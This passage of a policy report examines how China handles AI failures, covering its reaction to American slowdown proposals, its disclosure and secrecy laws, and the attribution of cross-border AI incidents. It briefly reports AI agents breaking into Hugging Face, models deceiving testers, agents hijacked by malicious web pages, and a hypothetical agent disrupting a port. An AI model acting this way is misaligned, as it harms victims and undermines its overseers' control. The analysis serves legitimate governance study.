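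Accounts also differ on what the reporter asked. Xinhua's English and Chinese reports present Guo's remark as a reply to the calls for a slowdown. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) says the reporter asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Xinhua's Russian report mentions both subjects. Thorbecke concludes that Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as fearmongering. That is possible, but Guo may have objected mainly to what Amodei had written about China.

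Beijing was issuing its own warnings at the time. Chen Yixin's essay had appeared the day before Guo spoke, and TC260 published its new framework on the same day as Guo's remarks. Rao (2026) pointed out the contrast in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. China's security doctrine allows both positions because it treats development and security as equally necessary.

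#### The "Cold War script"

The Global Times was harsher, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" for containing China in a commentary available through Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The newspaper accepted that AI had created real risks for all humanity, including loss of control. But it argued that shutting China out would make them worse, since China supplies so much of the world's open AI.

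Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the phrase "Cold War script" to Beijing. The Global Times often takes a more combative line than Chinese diplomats, and its commentaries are not government statements. Stan also reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Neither Xinhua's reports nor The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) mentions that accusation.

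Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) correctly describes an important part of Amodei's plan, quoting him as writing that the restrictions would "slow China's progress". A Chinese official would have little reason to accept a plan whose early steps are meant to leave China further behind. But that doesn't make the danger less real, and the commentary suggests no other way to control the pace of development.

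### What Chinese experts and executives say

Many of the Chinese experts quoted in the press doubted the American companies' motives. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. The newspaper pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market became public. OpenAI had also released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that month. Some Americans, including David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made the same criticism.

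Other commentators saw the proposal as a trap. Li Yuhua, in Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), compared it to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have a guest killed. If China joined a slowdown, American standards for testing models and monitoring computing power might limit its ability to catch up, but if it refused, others could blame it for rejecting responsibility for AI safety.

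Some experts suspected both sides of the American debate over slowing AI development. President Trump and other politicians opposed a slowdown because they wanted to stay ahead of China, while companies called for one. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who interpreted both positions as ways to preserve American dominance. His argument is hard to test because it is consistent with either slowing down or speeding up.

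Chinese experts' views on outside assessments were more mixed than the attacks on Amodei suggest. On 18 September the Global Times quoted Liu Dian as saying that third-party audits would burden smaller companies more than leading ones. Ten days later, in the coverage of the UN brief, Zeng called for neutral bodies to monitor AI companies, which is close to the first step in Amodei's plan. Experts can want independent checks and still worry about who writes the rules.

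Chinese state media choose which experts to quote, so these interviews don't show how common each view is in China.

#### Eric Xu's case for catching up first

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, took the American warnings more seriously. On 17 September he suggested that American companies, which have far more computing power, might see risks that Chinese developers could not. He concluded that the Chinese "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, while balancing development against risk, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026).

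Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, partly agrees. Qian says in *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan 2026) that researchers at American labs may see more dangerous things because AI there is more advanced. But this doesn't mean that China should speed up. Developers who wait until they experience a danger themselves may first learn about it from a serious accident. They could learn more safely from the July attack, as Sun suggested.

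Huawei also has a commercial interest, since it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models. Chinese developers already see some of the risks. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Regulators are also acting before Chinese models catch up. Reuters reports that China is drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

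#### Limits on cooperation

Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects only voluntary cooperation between the two countries. In an October interview, Huang said a binding agreement would be hard to verify and would affect each side's control over its own technology. More realistic steps include exchanges between scientists and notices about malicious use or abnormal incidents.

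Opposition to a slowdown had not weakened by December. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding it back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

### Would a Chinese victim change the response?

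None of the Chinese officials, experts or state media quoted above called the July attack an act of aggression by the United States. They used it to argue about open models, American supervision and who should write the rules for AI. In the Asian Winter Games case, by contrast, Chinese police said they had found American intelligence agents behind attacks on systems in China.

The comparison suggests that Beijing would respond differently if the victim were Chinese, but this is an inference because no such case is known. In July the victim was American, so few people would have suspected Washington of ordering the attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, investigators would have had an obvious foreign suspect during the five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Police or the Ministry of State Security would probably have joined the investigation, and state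 media would have had less reason to present the attack as a lesson in openness.

A late admission would make things worse. Australia waited about three months to hear from OpenAI. If a Chinese ministry waited that long, its officials might suspect that the company had told the US government first, or that the accident was a cover story.

Even if the victim were Chinese, Beijing might not accuse a foreign government. OpenAI's admission gave investigators an explanation that didn't involve a government, and a prompt admission with detailed logs would help a Chinese victim too. Beijing could then demand compensation and stricter American oversight, and cite the accident as further evidence for its own approach to AI governance. It would find it much harder to respond this way if the agents had entered a power grid or a military network, where even an accident could expose secrets or endanger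 lives.

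## Does treating AI failures as security matters lead to concealment or to faster control?

Treating AI failures as security matters probably leads to both concealment and faster control. Once China's leaders are alarmed, they can stop a failing AI system quickly. But the same concern for security gives local officials and companies reasons to delay reporting bad news, and it limits what outsiders learn about the cause. In past disasters, the forceful response usually came after a delay. Officials are therefore likely to control a failure that everyone can see, such as stalled robotaxis, faster than one that only a company's engineers would notice.

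### The case for concealment

Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, made the best-known version of this argument. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They wrote that the danger of AI accidents was "most severe in China", partly because of how officials there handle bad news. The argument has four steps:

1. Local officials risk their positions if they report trouble to their superiors.
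2. They suppress the news, so higher levels of government lose the time in which the problem was still small.
3. Censors limit coverage, and the public can't press for changes.
4. Companies and regulators elsewhere learn little, which makes a similar accident more likely. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia".

An official of ordinary honesty could take the first step toward concealment. Suppose an AI system in a county hospital has recommended wrong doses for a week. The county's health director would certainly face an unpleasant inquiry after reporting it. Having the fault fixed quietly would risk a much worse punishment, but only if someone found out, so hiding it looks safer whenever discovery seems unlikely.

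Drexel and Kelley also describe officials who benefited from concealment. In the 1990s, at least one million Chinese people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many were later promoted. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley adds that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely reach a wide audience.

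A year later, CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) asserted an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China. It cited the Party's push to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. The push for speed would make accidents more frequent, while mismanagement and censorship would make them harder to contain and to learn from.

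Both texts argue from history and from the nature of authoritarian government. In 2023 Drexel and Kelley accepted that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis. Some of their claims, and some from Kelley's interview, are also out of date. Kelley said then that few people in China were warning about AI, but by 2026 Xi Jinping himself was calling for AI to stay under human control.

Chinese officials hid disasters long before Xi announced the comprehensive national security concept in 2014, so the argument that they would conceal AI failures doesn't depend mainly on it. The concept could still make concealment worse, because it makes accidents more politically damaging and brings in agencies that work in secret.

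### Three precedents

#### SARS, 2002–03

The first known cases of SARS, a respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Drexel and Kelley write that the government covered up the outbreak for about four months. The virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774.

Secrecy rules contributed to the delay because they made an outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry announced it. A local doctor or official who warned the public could therefore be breaking the law. In April 2003 the leadership changed course, dismissing the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and mobilising the whole country against the disease. The outbreak was over by July.

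SARS is a poor match for most AI failures. A virus keeps spreading whatever its discoverers do, while a company can switch off a faulty chatbot that runs on its own servers. The comparison works better for an open-weight model with a dangerous flaw, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, and each day of silence would make the problem harder to reverse.

#### The Wenzhou train crash, 2011

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signalling equipment, and a design flaw made the system show an occupied stretch of track as clear. Workers soon buried parts of the wreckage at the site, and many people concluded that railway officials were destroying evidence.

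Drexel and Kelley use the buried wreckage at Wenzhou as a literal example of how the government hides information. They group the crash with scandals over toothpaste and infant formula, and argue that the reforms the government promised afterward had "limited impacts on public safety".

That judgement is too harsh for Wenzhou. In August the government suspended approvals for new railway projects and ordered safety checks. In December, five months after the crash, it published an investigation that blamed the flawed equipment and poor management. China's high-speed network grew to several times its size over the next decade without another collision on that scale.

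The Wenzhou train crash is the closest of the three precedents to an AI failure, because an automated system gave false information and people relied on it. The official response also resembles the one to the Wuhan robotaxi outage. But five months after the crash, the Wenzhou investigators had published their report, while Baidu still hadn't explained the outage after the same amount of time.

#### The first weeks of COVID-19

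According to Drexel and Kelley, China spent $850 million after SARS on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. Yet China did not acknowledge that COVID-19 could spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in Wuhan in December 2019. Drexel and Kelley estimate that seven million people had left Wuhan by then. The authorities also harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to share information.

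Some of that delay came from doctors needing time to identify an unknown virus and work out how it spread, rather than from concealment. But punishing people who spoke up made that uncertainty harder to resolve.

On 23 January, three days after the leadership acknowledged the danger, the authorities closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. Few governments could have imposed such a lockdown so quickly.

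COVID-19 is the most worrying precedent for AI because China already had a modern reporting system when the outbreak began. The CAC's rules give most companies four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but that deadline helps only if someone recognises the incident and grades it honestly. If a model occasionally leaked data or deceived its testers, the failures might look like unrelated bugs for weeks. Its developer would be more like Wuhan's doctors than the railway officials in Wenzhou, who could not deny that two trains had collided.

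### The case for faster control

China's regulators start with some advantages. Public AI services must register and pass security reviews before launch, so officials know who runs a service and whom to call when it fails. The CAC's 2023 measures also require providers that detect illegal content or misuse to "promptly" stop generating the material and inform the authorities, according to *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

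If the provider does too little, regulators can suspend the service under the Cybersecurity Law. A hosted chatbot could go offline within hours of the order, because the company only has to cut off access to its own servers.

The Wuhan robotaxi outage is the best measure of response time to an actual AI failure. Apollo Go stopped taking orders in the city the next day, and the nationwide inspection campaign began two weeks later. Officials in Wuhan had earlier taken about that long to decide what to say about the coronavirus.

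Treating AI as a security matter can also produce more public information. In early 2026, WeChat users forwarded one warning about OpenClaw, the open-source agent, more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. The national network emergency team then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide covering the agent from installation to removal.

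This counts against the idea that Chinese officials hide every AI danger. But openness was easy here because no Chinese official had built or approved OpenClaw and the publicity threatened nobody's career. A flaw in an AI system that a provincial government had bought for its hospitals would be a much harder test of openness.

Fast control also depends on attention from senior officials. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites Concordia AI's 2025 survey of Chinese AI safety. The survey describes the CAC and the science ministry as relying on "campaign-style enforcement" that remains "selective and uneven". In a campaign, regulators pursue one kind of offence intensively for a few months. They may therefore respond faster to a failure that fits the current campaign than to one that doesn't.

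Regulators have limited power to withdraw a model once its weights are public, so the most important decision is whether to release them. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai disclosed a danger before it caused any reported harm, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the concealment argument were right. However, a warning about hacking ability also advertises how capable a model is, whereas a company gains much less from announcing that its product has injured someone.

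### What may people disclose?

#### Software flaws

Three government bodies issued China's rules on software vulnerabilities in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists the rules among the main cybersecurity regulations. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so the rules would probably cover an AI agent that a malicious web page can take over. They would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice with no attacker involved.

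The maker of a product must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, list fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000) for makers that refuse to comply or cause serious consequences. The rules also restrict researchers. If a Chinese researcher found a flaw in another company's AI agent, they would apply roughly as follows:

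| Whom the researcher wants to tell | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| The agent's maker, in China or abroad | Allowed |
| The industry ministry | Encouraged |
| The public | Allowed once the maker has dealt with the flaw; earlier only through the authorities, after a joint assessment |
| Another foreign developer whose agent has the same flaw | Banned until the information is public |

During major national events, researchers also need the police ministry's approval to publish. They must not exaggerate a flaw or release tools made for exploiting it.

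Some of this is ordinary good practice. Security researchers in many countries give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, because early publication helps attackers. China is unusual in requiring that its government be told about the flaw so soon.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the industry ministry shares vulnerability reports with the police ministry and the network emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Chinese intelligence officers may therefore learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it, and could use it to hack foreign targets. An Australian commentary in The Strategist, *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, similarly argues that the rules treat flaws as strategic resources.

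Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team's own database published fewer flaws after the rules took effect. In 2022 the team stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery and power plants. They think the team was probably waiting for repairs before publishing, so the decline doesn't prove that officials were hoarding flaws.

Companies have good reason to tell the industry ministry early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and privately told the foundation that maintains it. That was the right thing to do for the software's users around the world, but a month later the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the company was apparently punished for failing to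 report the flaw directly and promptly to the ministry.

#### State secrets

The revised State Secrets Law, in force since 1 May 2024, is broader. It defines a state secret as information that affects national security or interests and that officials have classified through a legal procedure. The categories include secret matters in science and technology, national security work and criminal investigations. An AI failure isn't automatically secret, and under the law officials must publish whatever other laws require them to make public.

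How officials investigate a failure could affect who learns what caused it. If a power company treated a blackout as a software fault, its engineers might present their findings at an industry conference. But the Ministry of State Security could classify the same findings if it suspected sabotage, and other power companies might never learn which setting to change.

The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which don't qualify as state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if they leaked. An embarrassing failure of a tax office's AI agent could easily fit that description. Internet companies must stop transmitting information that they suspect reveals a state secret, and report it to the authorities. Since a company can't always know what officials have classified, it may remove more than the law requires.

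Foreign monitoring could strengthen this caution. Drexel and Kelley recommend that the United States and other countries monitor safety at advanced AI laboratories, as Washington has done with Chinese biological laboratories and nuclear reactors. The MSS would see some of that monitoring as espionage, giving it another reason to tell Chinese laboratories to say less about their accidents.

### How much do Chinese developers disclose?

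Chinese companies publish very little about incidents and new risks. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025) reviewed 30 AI companies in the two countries and found that 60 percent of the American companies, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about new risks involving their products or users. The American Security Project campaigns for American leadership in AI, so it had an interest in this result, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

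Other comparisons make the divide look less national. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the other companies it assessed. The weaker group included the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, partly because they disclosed little, but it also included the American companies xAI and Meta.

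The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and said it had some useful incident-response systems. It also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Companies can silence staff for commercial reasons, even without a security ministry's involvement.

AI agents are poorly documented almost everywhere. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 agents that found published information on known security incidents or concerns for only five. Five of the 30 were Chinese, and only one of those had a published safety framework or compliance standard.

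Voluntary promises haven't closed the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

#### Why a low count is ambiguous

A company that publishes no incidents may have had none, hidden them, or reported them only to the government. The last is particularly important in China, where the law requires private reports that companies elsewhere may not have to make. The American Security Project measured what companies tell the public, so a Chinese developer could report every serious failure to the CAC on time and still count as completely silent.

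The CAC may not know the true number either, because its reporting rules can miss minor incidents and even some deadly ones.

Incident databases can't fill the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database depends heavily on press coverage, so it will miss Chinese failures that censors keep out of the news or that only local newspapers report. The increase may also reflect wider use of AI or more attention from journalists.

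Silence about safety work is just as hard to interpret. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous abilities without telling the public. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. A company might keep such tests quiet because bad results would attract regulators, or because it sees no commercial benefit in publishing them.

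Outside testing partly substitutes for disclosure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, invited Chinese companies to submit models for safety tests in June and July 2026. The academy planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Registration was voluntary, so companies with the weakest safeguards could stay away.

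Concordia AI runs its own tests and publishes unwelcome findings from inside China. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Researchers can run such tests on open-weight models without the developer's permission, which makes weaknesses in many Chinese models hard to hide. But they can't use these tests to find out whether a model has already harmed a hospital patient or deleted a bank's records. Outsiders still depend on the company, the victim or the government to disclose such incidents.

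## What could happen if an AI incident crossed the US–China border and its cause was unclear?

Chinese officials would probably investigate such an incident as a suspected attack from the first day, but wait weeks before publicly blaming anyone. Their conclusion would depend mostly on who seemed to have run the AI system and how soon its developer came forward. In September 2026 Beijing and Washington agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but a message from Washington through it wouldn't prove that the incident was accidental. No incident of this kind in China is publicly known, so these predictions are inferred from other cases.

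### Why is the origin hard to establish?

The company that developed an AI agent's model, the company that owns the server it runs on and the party that gives it its task may each be in a different country. Sun Chenghao discusses this problem in the context of terrorist propaganda in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a study of AI misuse from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Sun writes that police in one country can do little about a supplier, server or user in another.

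Suppose an agent deletes a Chinese hospital's appointment records, and the hospital's logs lead to a server in the Netherlands. The server's owner may know the customer only by a false name and a stolen credit card. If the agent used an American company's hosted model, that company may have a record of the instructions. But if the user went through one of the relay services that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) warned about in June, the company would see only the relay operator's account. The user might even be in China, like the Hunan undergraduates who used Claude to look for software flaws.

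An open-weight model is harder to trace because anyone can alter it and run it without contacting its developer. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, writes in the study that developers can hardly track how people use such a model, which complicates investigations and questions of international responsibility.

Investigators may not be able to tell which model an agent used. A model trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation, can pick up that model's style or give that model's name when asked what it is. Text that sounds like Claude is therefore weak evidence that Claude wrote it.

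Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua study, warns that the world lacks effective ways to trace AI outputs, so groups could stage "false flag" operations, attacks designed to look like someone else's. A criminal gang that wanted China to blame Washington could rent American servers and use an American model.

### Accident, crime or state attack?

An accident is harm that nobody ordered. Criminal misuse is harm that someone ordered, usually for money, revenge or a cause, and a state attack is harm that a government ordered or knowingly supported. All three can do the same damage, so investigators need to find out who gave the agent its instructions and why.

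| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Instructions for a legitimate task, and logs showing where the agent went wrong | The developer could edit the logs or release only some of them |
| Criminal misuse | Instructions to attack, a ransom demand, or payments to a known gang | Governments sometimes hire criminals or imitate them |
| State attack | Tools or servers that an intelligence agency has used before, intercepted messages, or witnesses | Others can copy the tools, and governments rarely publish their best evidence |

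Gathering this evidence can take days or months. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack after five days but took about three months to notify Australia. Harbin police took two months to name suspects after the Asian Winter Games. A developer with complete logs can recognise an accident within days if it checks them. Showing that a government was behind an attack usually takes much longer and leaves more doubt.

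Laws in both countries also slow the exchange of evidence. American law generally bars online services from giving the contents of users' communications directly to a foreign government. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The usual alternative is a formal request for legal assistance. In 2013 a White House review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A cloud company may have deleted its logs by then.

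In the first week, officials might therefore have little more than network addresses and the developer's word.

### What have the two governments agreed?

The official talks on AI began under President Biden. Fudan University traces them to a November 2023 meeting in San Francisco, where Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue. The two sides met in Geneva the following May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that National Security Council and State Department officials led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

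In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher who contributed to the Tsinghua study, calls the statement largely symbolic but sees it as a sign that the two rivals can agree on risks neither could bear. The statement would not help if an AI incident caused a port or bank to fail.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal excluded chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries had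 agreed on both a dialogue and an incident channel.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The US raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in nearly identical words |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, to meet by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", to meet in November, and an incident channel |
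| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are needed, and humans must be involved in military decisions | AI should stay "always under human control" |

The September accounts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) uses only "AI". The difference is trivial, but even after a friendly summit the two governments published different versions of what they had agreed.

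The November accounts differ more. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. After the talks, Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some guardrails but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Bessent also described an agreement on military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

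### Who would answer the incident channel?

Neither government's September statement names an office to run the channel, the incidents it covers or a deadline for reporting them. Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

Reports differ on which incidents the US–China channel would cover. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the American proposal as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats. In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, a brief and less reliable report, limits the channel to incidents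 involving each country's own models. That limit would be hard to apply if someone in a third country altered an American open-weight model and used it against China.

The channel also took time to set up. A week after the summit, Axios ran the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes described the two countries as still developing the system.

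US Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the channel, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the pre-summit AI talks as part of economic and trade consultations. If the same officials ran the channel, a warning from Washington would first reach Chinese trade negotiators. They would have to pass it to the police, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the MSS, whose investigators might distrust it. But the negotiators already know their American counterparts, which could make them more helpful in an emergency than a new technical office that nobody has dealt with.

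Separately, China's foreign ministry says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stable relations last.

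Thorbecke criticises the AI channel as "inherently retroactive" and would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly. The criticism is fair if the aim is to prevent accidents, but a victim trying to establish who caused one needs an explanation afterwards. Direct contact between engineers could still be faster than a message through two governments. Researchers already have some unofficial contact through CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019.

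### Did crisis contacts work before?

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other side's pilot.

The two governments resolved the crisis through diplomats, without agreeing on the cause. The American ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. The United States did not accept blame for the collision. This wording allowed China to present the letter as an apology while Washington denied that it was one.

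The dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023 went worse. Washington said the balloon was spying on the United States, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, the Pentagon called China's military on a crisis line, but Thorbecke recalls that Beijing would not take the call. China's defence ministry said it refused because Washington had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

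The phone line worked, but Chinese officials chose not to talk. The American secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing over the balloon. Later, in late June, the Pentagon said it believed the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States.

In both cases everyone could see whose aircraft or balloon was involved. After an AI incident, investigators might not know whose system was involved. But neither side would be holding the other's crew, so both would have more time to settle the matter quietly.

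### What do Tsinghua's researchers propose?

The Tsinghua study grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 and appeared the following month. It concerns "non-state actors" such as terrorist groups and criminal gangs. CISS does research for the foreign ministry and other government departments, but the six essays are not government policy.

Qi Haotian of Peking University wants the two countries to start with specific dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power systems, without trying to agree on political values. They could adopt similar safeguards against models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. Regulators and research institutes could hold limited technical exchanges, and experts could discuss hypothetical emergencies in unofficial talks.

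Sun's proposals would do more to establish where an attack came from. Under the United Nations' counter-terrorism framework, governments would notify each other quickly about AI misuse and cooperate better on electronic evidence and cross-border investigations. Cloud companies would also check the identity of customers who train large models. These checks would miss many attackers, because someone can run an agent on a small rented server without training anything.

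Lu proposes joint tests of advanced models and a shared record of important cases. In the longer term, Lu wants a binding agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It would set minimum standards for checking the security of open-source models. Such checks could make dangerous models harder to obtain, though they wouldn't identify the people who use them.

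In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Xiao objects to this change of language, arguing that talking about AI mainly in terms of national security makes cooperation harder. Xiao wants governments to define clearly which AI risks really threaten national security. This is sensible advice, but it would also apply to Beijing's own very broad doctrine.

These proposals are easiest to apply when both governments can condemn the same terrorist or gang. Their main weakness is that they are harder to apply to an accident at an American AI company, or to an attack that one government suspects the other of ordering. In the study, the legal scholar Li Qiang defines non-state actors more broadly, to include companies and universities. Li also wants prompt incident reports and shared threat information, which would also help after an accident.

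### An invented case: a port stops for a day

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent enters the scheduling system of a large container port in eastern China at 6 a.m. It cancels the plan that assigns ships to berths and cranes, and the port needs 24 hours to recover. No one is hurt, and no one demands a ransom. The agent used a hosted American model and ran on a server in Singapore that was rented under a false name. The model's developer stays silent for two weeks. US–China relations are unremarkable at the time. The analysis that follows is inference.

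If the government had designated the system as critical infrastructure, a 24-hour disruption would reach the highest grade under the CAC's thresholds, possibly before anyone knew the cause.

Police would look for an attacker, and the MSS would probably join them, because a foreign server and an American model resemble the evidence in the Asian Winter Games case. A likely early public response is a technical statement about an attack from abroad that blames no government. In the Games case, even that kind of report took seven weeks to appear.

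#### If the model were Chinese

If the agent had used a Chinese open-weight model, Chinese officials would find it harder to link the incident to the United States. They might also avoid naming the model, since state media had used the Hugging Face case to argue for Chinese open models. The CAC could question the developer about its safeguards.

The incident could still be a foreign attack, because anyone abroad can download the model. In both the fake train crash case and the Harbin case, police pursued the people they blamed, whatever model was involved. The model's origin would probably affect publicity more than the judgement about who was responsible.

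#### If investigators identified the operator

The operator's identity would probably matter most. If the agent belonged to a Chinese freight company and had cancelled the plan while trying to move one shipment forward, the case would probably become a regulatory matter under the 2026 policy on agents. The MSS might still use the case to warn companies about foreign AI tools.

If the operator were a criminal gang in a third country, the police would have a suspect whom Washington could help catch. The two governments have recently cooperated in this way on drugs. China's foreign ministry says they solved several cases together and caught dozens of suspects.

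It would be much worse if Chinese investigators traced the incident to an American company with a Pentagon contract, even if the company's AI agent had been doing harmless research on shipping. Chinese investigators implicated two American universities in the Games case on thin evidence, so officials would probably see a contractor's mistake as an act of the American government.

#### If the developer came forward at once

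If the developer contacted the port and China's network emergency team within a day and shared as much of the agent's log as the law allowed, Chinese engineers could compare the log with the port's records. If the times and commands matched, and the instructions described an ordinary task, an accident would be much easier to believe.

The mild Chinese reaction to the Hugging Face attack supports this, although the victim there was American. If Washington learned of an incident first and told Beijing through the incident channel, suspicious Chinese officials might ask what it had done in the meantime. That would still be better than Beijing learning the truth from a journalist three months later.

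#### If the political timing were different

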